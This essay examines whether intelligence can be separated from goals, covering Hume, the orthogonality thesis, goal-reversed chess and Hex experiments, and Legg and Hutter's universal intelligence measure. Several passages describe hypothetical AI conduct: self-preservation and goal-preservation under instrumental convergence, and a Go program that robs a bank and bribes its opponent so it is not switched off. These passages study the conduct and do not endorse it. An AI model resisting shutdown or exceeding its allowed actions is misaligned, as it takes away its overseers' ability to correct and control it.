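# Whether intelligence can be separated from goals, and how humanity might choose its collective goals before AI amplifies them

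## Four claims about intelligence and goals

People commonly speak of intelligence and goals as separate. A clever person, for example, may spend a lifetime on medicine or on fraud. Moral philosophers have long asked whether the two are really separate, or whether a person can work out what to want by reasoning. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the question again because they expect to build systems that are far better than people at achieving goals, and they need to know whether such systems would also come to have good goals. The question also arises for firms, states and whole societies, since stronger technology makes them more effective at pursuing whatever goals they have.

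### The vocabulary

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A person, a chess program and a firm can all be agents. It is hard to tell whether something has a goal, so Armstrong settles for an informal test in *General Purpose Intelligence*: a system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances presumably has ice cream among its goals.

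In this debate, *intelligence* means skill at achieving chosen ends across many situations. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes it as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This is much narrower than the everyday meaning, which can also cover good judgement or moral insight, and some of the disagreement comes only from this difference in definition. People who take intelligence to include knowing what is worth wanting will find it absurd that a highly intelligent agent could want something worthless, and under their definition they are right.

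An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps the agent reach something else. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims. In chess, checkmate is the final goal and winning the opponent's queen is an instrumental one. *Values* are the standards by which a person, group or system ranks outcomes and actions. They often conflict and need not add up to a single goal.

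A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, uses it to score each available action *a* by its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability, given the agent's beliefs about the world, that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, and U(*o*) represents the agent's preferences. The two are independent in the formula, so U can change while P stays the same. But *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that classical decision theory assumes this independence, so the formula is not evidence that real minds work that way.

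*Reward*, finally, is the signal that a training process uses to strengthen some behaviour over other behaviour. The trained system's goal can differ from what was rewarded, though the two are easily confused. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes a failure called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its competence but pursues something other than what earned reward in training. For example, a program rewarded for reaching the exit in buildings where a green lamp always hung over it might learn to head skilfully for green lamps instead.

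### Hume on reason and passion

The modern debate starts from Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Action also requires "passions", by which he meant desires and emotions of every kind, including mild ones. We use reason to trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or to discover causes and effects. A merchant who adds up an account uses arithmetic, but only to learn what sum will settle the debt. Knowing that one thing causes another doesn't move a person who is indifferent to both. Hume thought the prospect of pleasure or pain gives us the impulse to act, and reasoning then shows us how to get the pleasure or avoid the pain.

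From this Hume inferred that reason cannot resist a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one. He therefore wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". His second argument was that a thing can be contrary to reason only if it misrepresents something, as a false belief does, and a passion represents nothing. So a passion is unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Outside those cases, no preference is contrary to reason, even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger.

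Hume still thought that reason could change what people want by correcting their beliefs. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops wanting it once he learns that it is not, and he drops a plan once he sees that it will fail. In present terms, better reasoning often changes instrumental goals. Hume also explained why thoughtful people can seem to get better aims from their thinking. Some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. On his account, a more thoughtful person may well act better, but only because they already had such passions.

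Philosophers still dispute whether Hume was right. Not all of the later claims about machines depend on his being right, and Bostrom says explicitly that his own claim does not.

### The claims

Four statements about intelligence and goals tend to run together in discussion.

- **(a) Goal-relativity.** One can call a system more or less intelligent only with respect to some goal or set of goals.
- **(b) The orthogonality thesis**, as Bostrom named it. More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.
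- **(c) Practical independence.** Among the agents that people, training or evolution in fact produce, greater intelligence does not make particular final goals more likely.
- **(d) Exchangeable goals.** An agent has a part that holds its goals, and one could replace that part and leave the rest as it was.

The four claims call for different kinds of evidence. Goal-relativity is a claim about what "intelligent" can mean and how anyone could measure intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so an argument against it must show that some large class of goals is impossible for a highly intelligent agent. Practical independence is a claim about frequencies, and only studying real agents and how they come about could settle it. Testing whether goals are exchangeable requires looking inside a particular agent, and the answer may differ between designs.

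### A chess engine that plays to get mated

Suppose someone gives a strong chess engine the opposite goal of getting its own king checkmated. This is easy against an ordinary opponent, who is trying to win, because both sides want the same result. The more informative version is a game in which each side wins by getting its own king mated, so both avoid giving mate if they can.

A typical engine looks ahead through moves and replies, giving every position *s* a value *v*(*s*) by a simple rule. If the game is over at *s*, the value is the result, say +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If it is the engine's turn, the value is the highest value among the positions reachable in one move, and if it is the opponent's turn, the lowest. Reversing the goal means swapping +1 and −1 at the end of the game, while the rule for looking ahead stays the same. With unlimited computing power, this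 swap would be enough for the engine to play the reversed game perfectly, because it could search every line to its end.

Real engines can't search that far. They stop after some number of moves and use an estimate instead of *v*(*s*). This creates a problem because the estimate comes from experience of which positions lead to ordinary wins.

Hobbyists have tried crude ways to make a chess engine play to lose. *Blunderbot* (NikiTricky2) has Stockfish, a leading engine, rank all legal moves, then plays the worst. The ranking assumes normal play after that move, so the bot doesn't plan how to force an unwilling opponent to mate it. *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess* (Birchfield, 2021) opened a forum discussion of another modified engine, in which one participant recalled Andworst, an engine whose author had simply inverted its evaluation of positions. H. G. Muller replied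 that this is a common mistake. A player who wants to be mated should start by playing much like a normal player, winning material until the opponent has only a king and a few pawns, and then force those pawns to deliver mate. Uri Blass posted a game in which White did this against a program that moves at random, and was mated on move 65. Another participant objected that an opponent also trying to lose would not fall into the same traps, so the game is weak evidence. Muller's comparison with Nim, a game of taking sticks from heaps, is firmer. The right strategy in Nim is the same whether taking the last stick wins or loses, until only one heap has more than one stick.

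So some of the old judgement still helps after the reversal, and the rest misleads. Researchers have measured how much still helps in a different board game, Hex. Two players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two opposite edges wins. In misère Hex, the first to do so loses. For *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues trained one neural network on each game for 20 hours of self-play. Each network estimates who will win from a position and which moves look promising, and a tree search uses both estimates to decide which moves to explore. Each network then played the other game against the network trained on it, with both sides using the same search and the same number of search steps.

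The transferred network won none of its 300 games, in either direction. Changing the board size did much less harm. A network trained on 9×9 Hex won 56% of its games on the 11×11 board against a network trained on that board, though it had also completed more rounds of training in its 20 hours.

After 20 more hours of training on misère Hex, the network from ordinary Hex won 98% of its games against one trained on misère Hex alone. It had trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for only 20, so the extra time may explain part of the margin. But a misère network retrained on ordinary Hex won only 45% of its games, despite the same advantage in training time. In *General Board Game Concepts*, a paper from much the same group, Piette, Stephenson and colleagues (2021) conclude that neither position estimates nor move preferences transfer well between the two games, although learned features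 can still be useful.

### What the example does to each claim

The chess examples support goal-relativity. The participant who remembered Andworst had found it impossible even to draw against the engine, because it always lost. The same moves make it hopeless at winning and superb at losing to an ordinary opponent. Another participant judged the modified Stockfish decent at not winning but poor at forcing the other side to win, so its rating also depends on the goal. Whether a broader measure could avoid this dependence, for instance by averaging over very many goals, is a separate question.

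Even if intelligence makes sense only relative to a goal, it doesn't follow that the two are inseparable and the orthogonality thesis is false. Goal-relativity means that "this agent is highly intelligent" has to be read as "this agent is highly skilled at reaching G", where G is some goal. Under the orthogonality thesis, for more or less any G there could be an agent that pursues G and is highly skilled at reaching it. Goal-relativity does make trouble for the phrase "level of intelligence", since it is unclear when a player of chess and a player of reversed chess are equally good. Armstrong largely avoids this problem by claiming only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

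The chess engine illustrates the orthogonality thesis but does not prove it. Nothing about looking ahead favours giving checkmate over receiving it, and a strong player of the reversed game is clearly possible. But the serious objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover that some goals are better than others and change its own accordingly. A chess engine cannot make that kind of discovery, so it does not help answer the objection. The thesis is also only about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent whatever goal one likes would be easy in practice.

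Chess could mislead us about practical independence. Nearly all strong engines play to win, but that is because people want sparring partners and analysis tools, not because greater strength produces that goal. A correlation between capability and good behaviour in AI systems would need the same scrutiny. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates orthogonality as the claim that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. This is weaker than practical independence, because a goal may be likely without being guaranteed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that scenarios which assume an absolute separation of intelligence from values are highly unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.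 If these premises are right, they count against practical independence, at least for evolved creatures. They do not count against the orthogonality thesis, because how intelligence has usually arisen does not limit how it could arise.

The claim that goals are exchangeable is the weakest of the four. Anyone can edit the line of code in the engine that defines the result of the game, but the thousands of estimates the engine learned under the old goal will still favour the old kind of position. Armstrong makes a similar distinction. If programmers write a utility function into an agent and the agent acts on it, they can substitute another, and the orthogonality thesis becomes trivially true for agents of that design. Neural networks, evolved programs and human beings do not work that way, and for them a utility function is at most an outsider's summary of their behaviour. *Searching for Goals*,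 a small experiment, looked for the goals inside a trained agent in a toy world and tried to redirect it. The experimenters could at least partly redirect the agent's reflexes towards other goals, but it had no long-range planning that they could redirect.

The failure of exchangeable goals does not refute the orthogonality thesis. In the Hex results, changing the rule for winning without changing the network could not turn the ordinary Hex player into a misère player. But a network of the same design, trained for the same number of hours, pursued the misère goal and beat the ordinary network in every game. Skill could therefore be paired with either goal, even though neither network could be turned into the other by replacing one part.

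### Why the answer matters for collective choice

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses the name "intelligence-completeness thesis" for the view that enough intelligence brings wisdom about goals. On this view, a truly intelligent agent would look further ahead, consider everyone affected and avoid irreversible losses, because doing so helps it achieve any goal it is given. If that is right, a society that gives a poor goal to very capable machines can expect them to correct much of the error, and the choice of goal matters less. *Architectural Wisdom* rejects the view, arguing that intelligence works within a given goal and that judging whether anyone should pursue the goal at all takes wisdom. If so, people have to choose the goals themselves, before anyone pursues them with much greater power. Armstrong warns that, as in ordinary programming, designers may build in exactly the goals they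 intended and realise only later that they really wanted something else. For a society facing this choice, the orthogonality thesis matters less than the two claims after it. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can be paired with bad goals, while practical independence concerns how likely such a pairing is. Whether people could repair a bad choice afterwards depends a good deal on how exchangeable the goals of their systems are.

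## Whether intelligence can be measured without naming a goal

A chess engine's rating depends on which result counts as success. One could try to remove this dependence by averaging an agent's results over very many goals. Legg and Hutter (2007) developed the best-known measure of this kind in *Universal Intelligence*. They started from an informal definition of intelligence, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part mathematically.

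### Legg and Hutter's measure

In their framework the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent answers with an action. An agent π then has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total cannot exceed 1 and where a computer could calculate how the environment behaves, including the odds of any chance events. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

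There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10 next, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Under this weighting, agents that expect the simpler pattern score higher.

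The formula has no separate term for a goal because each environment's rule for assigning reward defines the goal. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which two coins are tossed and the player keeps them after correctly guessing the number of heads. If someone changed the rule so that the player kept the coins only after a wrong guess, this would be a different environment in the formula, even though the coins would behave as before. Ordinary chess and chess in which a player wins by being checkmated are likewise two environments. A wide range of environments therefore includes a wide range of goals, and weighting the environments also weights the goals.

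Legg and Hutter use reward because a tester cannot tell every agent what to do. Animal trainers solve the same problem with food, but this mixes up the animal's ability to solve the task with its ability to work out what the task is. Reward also gives every agent in the framework one fixed goal in a narrow sense, to collect as much reward as possible. A brilliant agent that cared only about paperclips and ignored the reward signal would score poorly.

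The measure does capture part of what people mean by general intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among many, and it can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher.

But two agents and two environments are enough to show how much depends on the weights. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.2 and 0.9. With a weight of 3/4 on the first environment and 1/4 on the second, the scores are

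A: 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.725

B: 3/4 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.375

B leads by 0.725 to 0.375 if the weights are swapped, and the two tie at 0.55 if the weights are equal, although neither agent has changed. If the two environments differ only in what they reward, choosing between A and B is a choice between goals. An agent that did better in both environments would lead under any weights, so the problem arises only when agents have different strengths.

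### The choice of reference machine

The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula come from program length, which depends on the programming language. They therefore still involve a choice, though they look more objective than 3/4 and 1/4 picked by hand. The formula assumes an idealised computer, the *reference machine*, and an environment that takes a long program on one machine may take a very short one on another. Switching machines can lengthen the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one, but a constant of 10 bits can still change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

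The constant does limited harm when a system only makes predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that a predictor built on a different machine makes at most a fixed number of extra errors before the data correct it. They then show that agents that act have no such guarantee. Their test case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure but that no real computer could run.

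Leike and Hutter start with any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing". They describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, and therefore a very large weight. An AIXI that uses these weights expects very little reward if it breaks the rule. It never learns whether breaking the rule would really end its rewards, because everything it sees while obeying would be the same either way. It will disobey only if it already expects almost no reward from obeying.

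It follows that on some reference machine, doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as one likes. An AIXI built on an odd machine can also score close to the minimum when measured on the ordinary one. Ordinary AIXI scores close to 0, while other agents score close to 1, under an odd measure that gives nearly all its weight to an environment that forever punishes whatever first move AIXI would make and richly rewards any other.

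Leike and Hutter call the machines in two of their proofs unnatural, but ruling such machines out would require a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. One could require that a machine and some agreed standard machine can imitate each other with short programs, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. *Universal Intelligence* had already acknowledged that rankings can change with the machine, but it predicted that the choice among simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents, which may be true in practice.

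The requirement might not exclude much anyway. Suppose the machine is rigged so that AIXI breaks the favoured rule only when it expects less than 1% of the maximum reward. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the rigged machine can then imitate the ordinary one with at most 7 extra bits. The program the ordinary machine needs to imitate the rigged one grows with the length of the rule's description, but a rule such as "do nothing" can be described very briefly.

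The measure is also narrower than the phrase "wide range of environments" suggests. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) uses a complexity cut-off of 100 bits as an example, and notes that almost all environments are more complex than that, yet the ones at or below it determine almost the whole score.

One could compare agents without a single score or any weighting of environments by calling A more intelligent than B only if A does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that this comparison never ranks one agent above another when all computable environments are included. If two agents behave differently, they choose different actions in some situation. One environment leads to that situation and then rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's, while another environment does the opposite. Ranking agents without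 weights is therefore possible only after someone has narrowed the list of environments.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to further strengthen the case for relativity. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) explains the version for search problems. A search problem is a function that gives every option a value, and a search method tries options to find good ones. If every possible function counts equally, all methods perform equally well on average. A method that always moves towards better options is then no better than one that always moves towards worse ones.

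Counting shows the version for learning most easily. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to guess what 0 gives. Nearly everyone would guess 0, but 19^16 functions fit the three observations, and exactly 19^15 of them give each of the nineteen possible answers. The data alone do not favour any answer, so the learner must already prefer some functions to others. That preference cannot come from experience with earlier problems alone, because guessing what the next problem will be like is itself a learning problem.

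Tests of intelligence rely on such a preference too. A tester who picks the system that does best on a sample of tasks expects it to do best on other tasks as well. Wolpert compares a scientist who chooses methods this way with one who chooses whichever method did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well. Wolpert doesn't recommend choosing the worst method, but he argues that choosing the best one depends on an assumption about which problems occur, and that nobody has managed to state this assumption precisely.

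The theorems do not show that all problems are equally likely, and Wolpert warns against reading them that way. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that when every function in a set is equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling any function's values among the options always gives a function in the set. They conclude that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

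*Universal Intelligence* answers the theorems by pointing out that its weights are not equal. This is correct, but Wolpert would add that unequal weights do not by themselves favour any particular method, and that one has to argue for the specific weights that do. Those weights depend on the choice of reference machine.

Two recent papers use the theorems to argue against the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle almost any intellectual task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) claims that the theorems rule out every definition that promises true generality. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that no notion of general learning is independent of a distribution of tasks. The second conclusion is better supported. The theorems do not refute Legg and Hutter's measure, because it specifies a distribution, but they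 do show that any measure of this kind needs one.

The unknown function can describe a fact or a goal, and the difference matters here. When an agent predicts, what happens in the world determines which function is correct, and agents in the same world face the same regularities. Ebtekar and colleagues propose judging simplicity from an "information vantage point", which includes everything the predictor already has access to. A rival can then predict better only to the extent that its program already contains information about the data. Better information therefore makes the weights less arbitrary for facts, but it has no comparable effect for goals, since two people can agree on every fact about a city and still want to go to different places in it.

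### Attempts to avoid naming a goal

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in 2019 that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. If two people reach the same strength at chess, one after fifty games and the other after five thousand, the first has shown more intelligence by this measure. This corrects a real distortion, since preparation alone no longer raises the score. But someone still has to decide which skills count, because Chollet defines efficiency over a chosen scope of tasks and his formula weights each task by how much the assessor values skill at it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* reports that Chollet himself acknowledges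 that even human intelligence is general only in a qualified sense.

David Gamez proposed dropping rewards and measuring a system's intelligence by its predictions. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the best argument that such a measure is objective. Suppose a forecaster thinks an outcome is 80% likely. If the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, claiming certainty averages 0.8 and honesty only 0.68, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, honesty averages −0.50 and a claim of 99% averages −0.93. The total logarithmic score is also the same whether one treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. Given the same information, minds that get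 better at predicting will also agree more, because they are all predicting the same world.

This settles how to score an answer but not which questions to ask. The supplement gives the example of an AI that predicts the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky. Much of the detail in each picture is the exact shape of the clouds, so a model could gain more points by predicting those shapes than by predicting rain, which is what a farmer wants to know. Similarly, one forecaster may be excellent on weather and poor on markets, and another the reverse. As with agents A and B, their ranking then depends on the mix of questions. Measuring intelligence by prediction doesn't require naming a goal for the agent, but the choice of questions still depends on the tester's interests.

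Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into *prediction* and *steering*, which means bringing about chosen outcomes, and they treat the choice of outcomes as a free parameter. In their example, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes. If both end up with pineapple pizza, Bob has steered well and Alice badly, but an observer who didn't know their tastes could not tell who had steered well.

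Their division therefore makes only steering relative to a goal. It also suggests that steering ability depends on the goal less than the pizza example implies, since one can teach people to drive without knowing where they will want to go. But the boundary between prediction and steering is not sharp. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that good prediction requires steering. A physicist has to design experiments and change plans when the magnets turn out to be too weak, and even deciding what to think about next is a choice about how to reach a goal. How well a system predicts will thus depend partly on which questions it is trying to answer.

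Another proposal is to measure an agent's intelligence by how well it tends to achieve the instrumental goals that most agents share. For example, an agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants staples both benefit from a large supply of energy, so we can compare how good they are at getting it. This corrects a fault in Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives a capable agent a low score if it ignores the reward. It also helps with assessing a system that gives wrong answers on purpose and would therefore fail any test of accuracy.

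But under this definition, some agents do badly because of what they want. An agent that wants to stop existing as soon as possible has no use for energy, however cleverly it pursues that aim, and a very impatient agent will neglect anything that takes a long time to produce results. The definition also fits some tasks poorly. Answering a single hard mathematical question may require great intelligence but offer no opportunity to gather resources.

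The phrase "most agents" raises a deeper difficulty because it assumes a way of counting possible goals, and such counts depend on how the goals are described. If someone picks a cube at random with a side between 0 and 1 metre, the chance that the side is under half a metre is one half when probability is spread evenly over lengths, but only one eighth when it is spread evenly over volumes. Probability can likewise be spread evenly over goals in many ways, which may give different answers about what most agents would want. Still, this proposal leaves less relativity than the others. Under many ways of counting, energy and knowledge would probably turn out to be useful, even if the results differed on nearly everything else.

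### Ability and motivation

Each of these measures depends on a choice of goals, tasks or questions, but the agent being measured need not care about what was chosen. Suppose a ten-year-old girl solves every puzzle in a test booklet. She doesn't care which shape completes the pattern. She does the puzzles because her teacher asked her to and she wants to go outside. Her score is relative to the test's goal, and we can infer almost nothing from it about what she wants for its own sake.

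Her brother is just as able, but he spends the hour drawing in the margins and scores zero. Anyone who knows him will say the score understates his intelligence, because he could have solved the puzzles if he had wanted to. Intelligence in this sense depends on what someone would achieve if they pursued a goal. A test records only what they did achieve, so it measures ability properly only if they were trying. This is why goal-relativity doesn't make intelligence inseparable from goals. A tester has to name a goal to measure the boy's ability, but the boy has that ability whether or not he adopts the goal.

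The meaning of "if he had wanted to" is fairly clear for the boy, since a promise of sweets might be enough to make him want to. It is less clear for some machines. For example, the network trained on ordinary Hex was hopeless at misère Hex until it had more training. Whether it was already able to play misère Hex depends on how much we may change the network before testing it. Such a system's ability to achieve a goal it doesn't have depends partly on how easily it can learn.

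Some people hold that only a system with goals of its own is intelligent. On this view, a chess program is a tool that makes its user more effective, and the intelligence belongs to the user. Legg and Hutter give this view some support when they remark that intelligence without any objective would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. But their own position is nearly the opposite, because they judge a system only by how well it performs and would accept even an enormous table of ready-made answers if it performed well enough. Much of this disagreement is about what the word "intelligence" means. Even if the stricter view is right, intelligence would require only some goal, not any particular one, so the orthogonality thesis would be unaffected.

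### Choosing the tests

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that choosing which tasks to use in a measure of intelligence is a value judgement. People who define AGI by a list of abilities are deciding which abilities matter, they say, and often present the decision as a technical one. Legg and Hutter had noticed the same problem in tests for people. Different cultures emphasise different abilities, so they thought a truly objective comparison of scores across cultures might be impossible. Across species, the choice can give absurd results. Legg and Hutter observe that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if the standard were number of offspring.

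The objection defeats any claim to have found a single value-free score, but it does not make test results arbitrary. Once people have agreed on the puzzles, who can solve them is a matter of fact. Legg and Hutter point out that standard intelligence tests give stable scores that predict success at school, though people have also chosen to value success at school. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the choice of standards to be democratic and open to the people it affects. The need to choose standards doesn't by itself justify this, but it does remove one excuse for leaving the choice to engineers.

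Google DeepMind's 2026 taxonomy of cognitive faculties divides general intelligence into faculties such as perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and compares a system with people on each. This is more modest than a universal score, since a profile would show where system A is strong and system B is weak without weighting the faculties to rank the two. But the list of faculties comes from the study of human minds, and someone still has to choose the tasks that test each one. The taxonomy also includes executive functions, such as planning and resisting distraction, which are skills for pursuing any goal. A high score on them would show that a system can stick to a goal a tester gives it, but not what it would pursue if nobody gave it one.

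## Whether any level of intelligence could serve any goal

According to the orthogonality thesis, knowing how intelligent a system is is not enough to tell what it would pursue if left alone. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" is in principle compatible with "more or less any final goal". His examples of goals a very intelligent machine might have include counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever.

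### Versions of the thesis

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. Bostrom points out that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or the processing power to let the goal guide its decisions. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid could exist, but if it could alter itself, it might not stay intelligent for long.

Armstrong concludes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He thinks only high intelligence is in dispute, since any agent can be made less effective. He instead claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that meets two conditions. The goal must be simple enough to use, because an agent that needed five years each time it checked its goal would achieve very little. The goal also must not refer to the agent's own intelligence, either directly ("I want to be an idiot") or indirectly,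 as when an agent wants to impress people who would like it to be an idiot.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the reference website Arbital, gives a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that if it is feasible to work out how to achieve a goal, some possible agent pursues that goal for its own sake. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be inefficient, unusually complicated or blind to anything about itself, and that its only difficulty is computing how to reach the goal. Some goals are impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. An agent that wanted this for its own sake would fail, but so would one that was paid to do it, so the example doesn't count against the thesis. The strong form would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and this blindness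 made it a worse planner than someone who made paperclips for money.

Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, even if their final goals are very different, because those instrumental goals help with so many final goals in so many situations. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*. His list includes staying in existence, reasoning better, improving technology, acquiring resources and keeping one's present final goals. An agent that wants there to be many paperclips in ten years will usually get more of them if it is still running then and still wants them. A machine whose only goal was to calculate pi could therefore be dangerous, since people might switch it off, and they occupy matter and energy that it could use for computing. How useful an instrumental goal is also depends on the agent's situation. For example, an agent with easy access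 to reliable experts has less reason to improve its own knowledge.

### The main argument

Supporters defend the thesis in several ways, but most of what they say fits into one argument, here put in terms of paperclips:

1. Intelligence is skill at finding means to ends.
2. An agent can work out how to make paperclips without valuing paperclips for their own sake.
3. A system that finds such plans can be connected to something that carries out whichever plan leads to the most paperclips.
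4. So a highly intelligent agent whose final goal is to make paperclips is possible.

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that people can plan for a goal without valuing it. He imagines aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips each policy would produce and looking for one that produced many, and they would still meet their basic needs, such as eating. The argument does not depend on the goal being paperclips, so it should extend to any goal that someone could pursue for pay.

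### Instrumental and general intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make the most direct challenge to defining intelligence as skill at finding means. They accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in this sense, which they call *instrumental* intelligence. But they dispute a larger argument that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Its premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses.

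People expect a superintelligent machine to escape human control because it would surpass humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Müller and Cannon call this *general* intelligence. But humans also think about their goals. They notice conflicts between them, revise some of them on ethical grounds and sometimes act on the revision, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do this too. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might not, but then it is unclear why it would be dangerous. Programs already play Go far better than any human, and they are not a threat because they only process what happens on the board.

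Müller and Cannon then imagine a Go program that does look beyond the board. It realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. They ask why it would not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them. To them, any line between the thoughts it can and cannot have seems arbitrary.

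Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that no such line is needed. A superintelligent Go player could consider all of these thoughts, since human beings can. It would not necessarily accept them, because an intelligent agent also avoids false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program understands "better" as "leads to more wins at Go", it will reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. If "better" means "causes less suffering", it can accept the claim and remain indifferent to suffering.

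Häggström also describes how a machine whose goal is to make paperclips might consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would have to compare the two by its current standard, the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. On Arbital, Yudkowsky makes the same point with a pill that would make Gandhi want to murder people. Gandhi would refuse the pill because he can foresee the murders and does not want them to happen.

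Häggström's position is stronger than Müller and Cannon's on whether a wider view leads to new final goals. Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier and general intelligence to the general of an army, who may see that losing a battle would help win the war. But the general still chooses between fighting and retreating by asking which would help win the war, so she is revising an instrumental goal, not a final one. A machine could take a wider view in the same way while looking for better means.

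But Häggström's account of reflection has a gap. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine could not see that another goal was worthier and adopt it, Häggström answered that in that case its final goal had never really been to make paperclips. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent agent can have a stable final goal of this kind. People often reflect differently. They may not know their final goals, or whether they have any, and they try out ways of living until one suits them. Häggström regards this flexibility as a symptom of confusion, not of greater intelligence. Even if he is right, his account applies best to agents that start with a clear final goal, and an agent with motives as muddled as ours might change more.

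Defining intelligence as skill at finding ways to achieve a goal therefore seems harmless, as long as the skill is broad enough to make an agent powerful. Yudkowsky argues that an agent able to build structures that capture the energy of whole stars would be just as powerful even if philosophers declined to call it intelligent.

### Planning without caring

The people the aliens pay would have many other motives. One of them might study electromagnetism out of curiosity and find a faster way to bend wire. An agent that wanted only paperclips would lack this curiosity, so it might fall behind agents with wider interests. On Arbital, Yudkowsky replies that anyone who makes this objection claims to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does. If scientific research leads to more paperclips, a good enough planner will see this at least as well as the critic does and will do the research.

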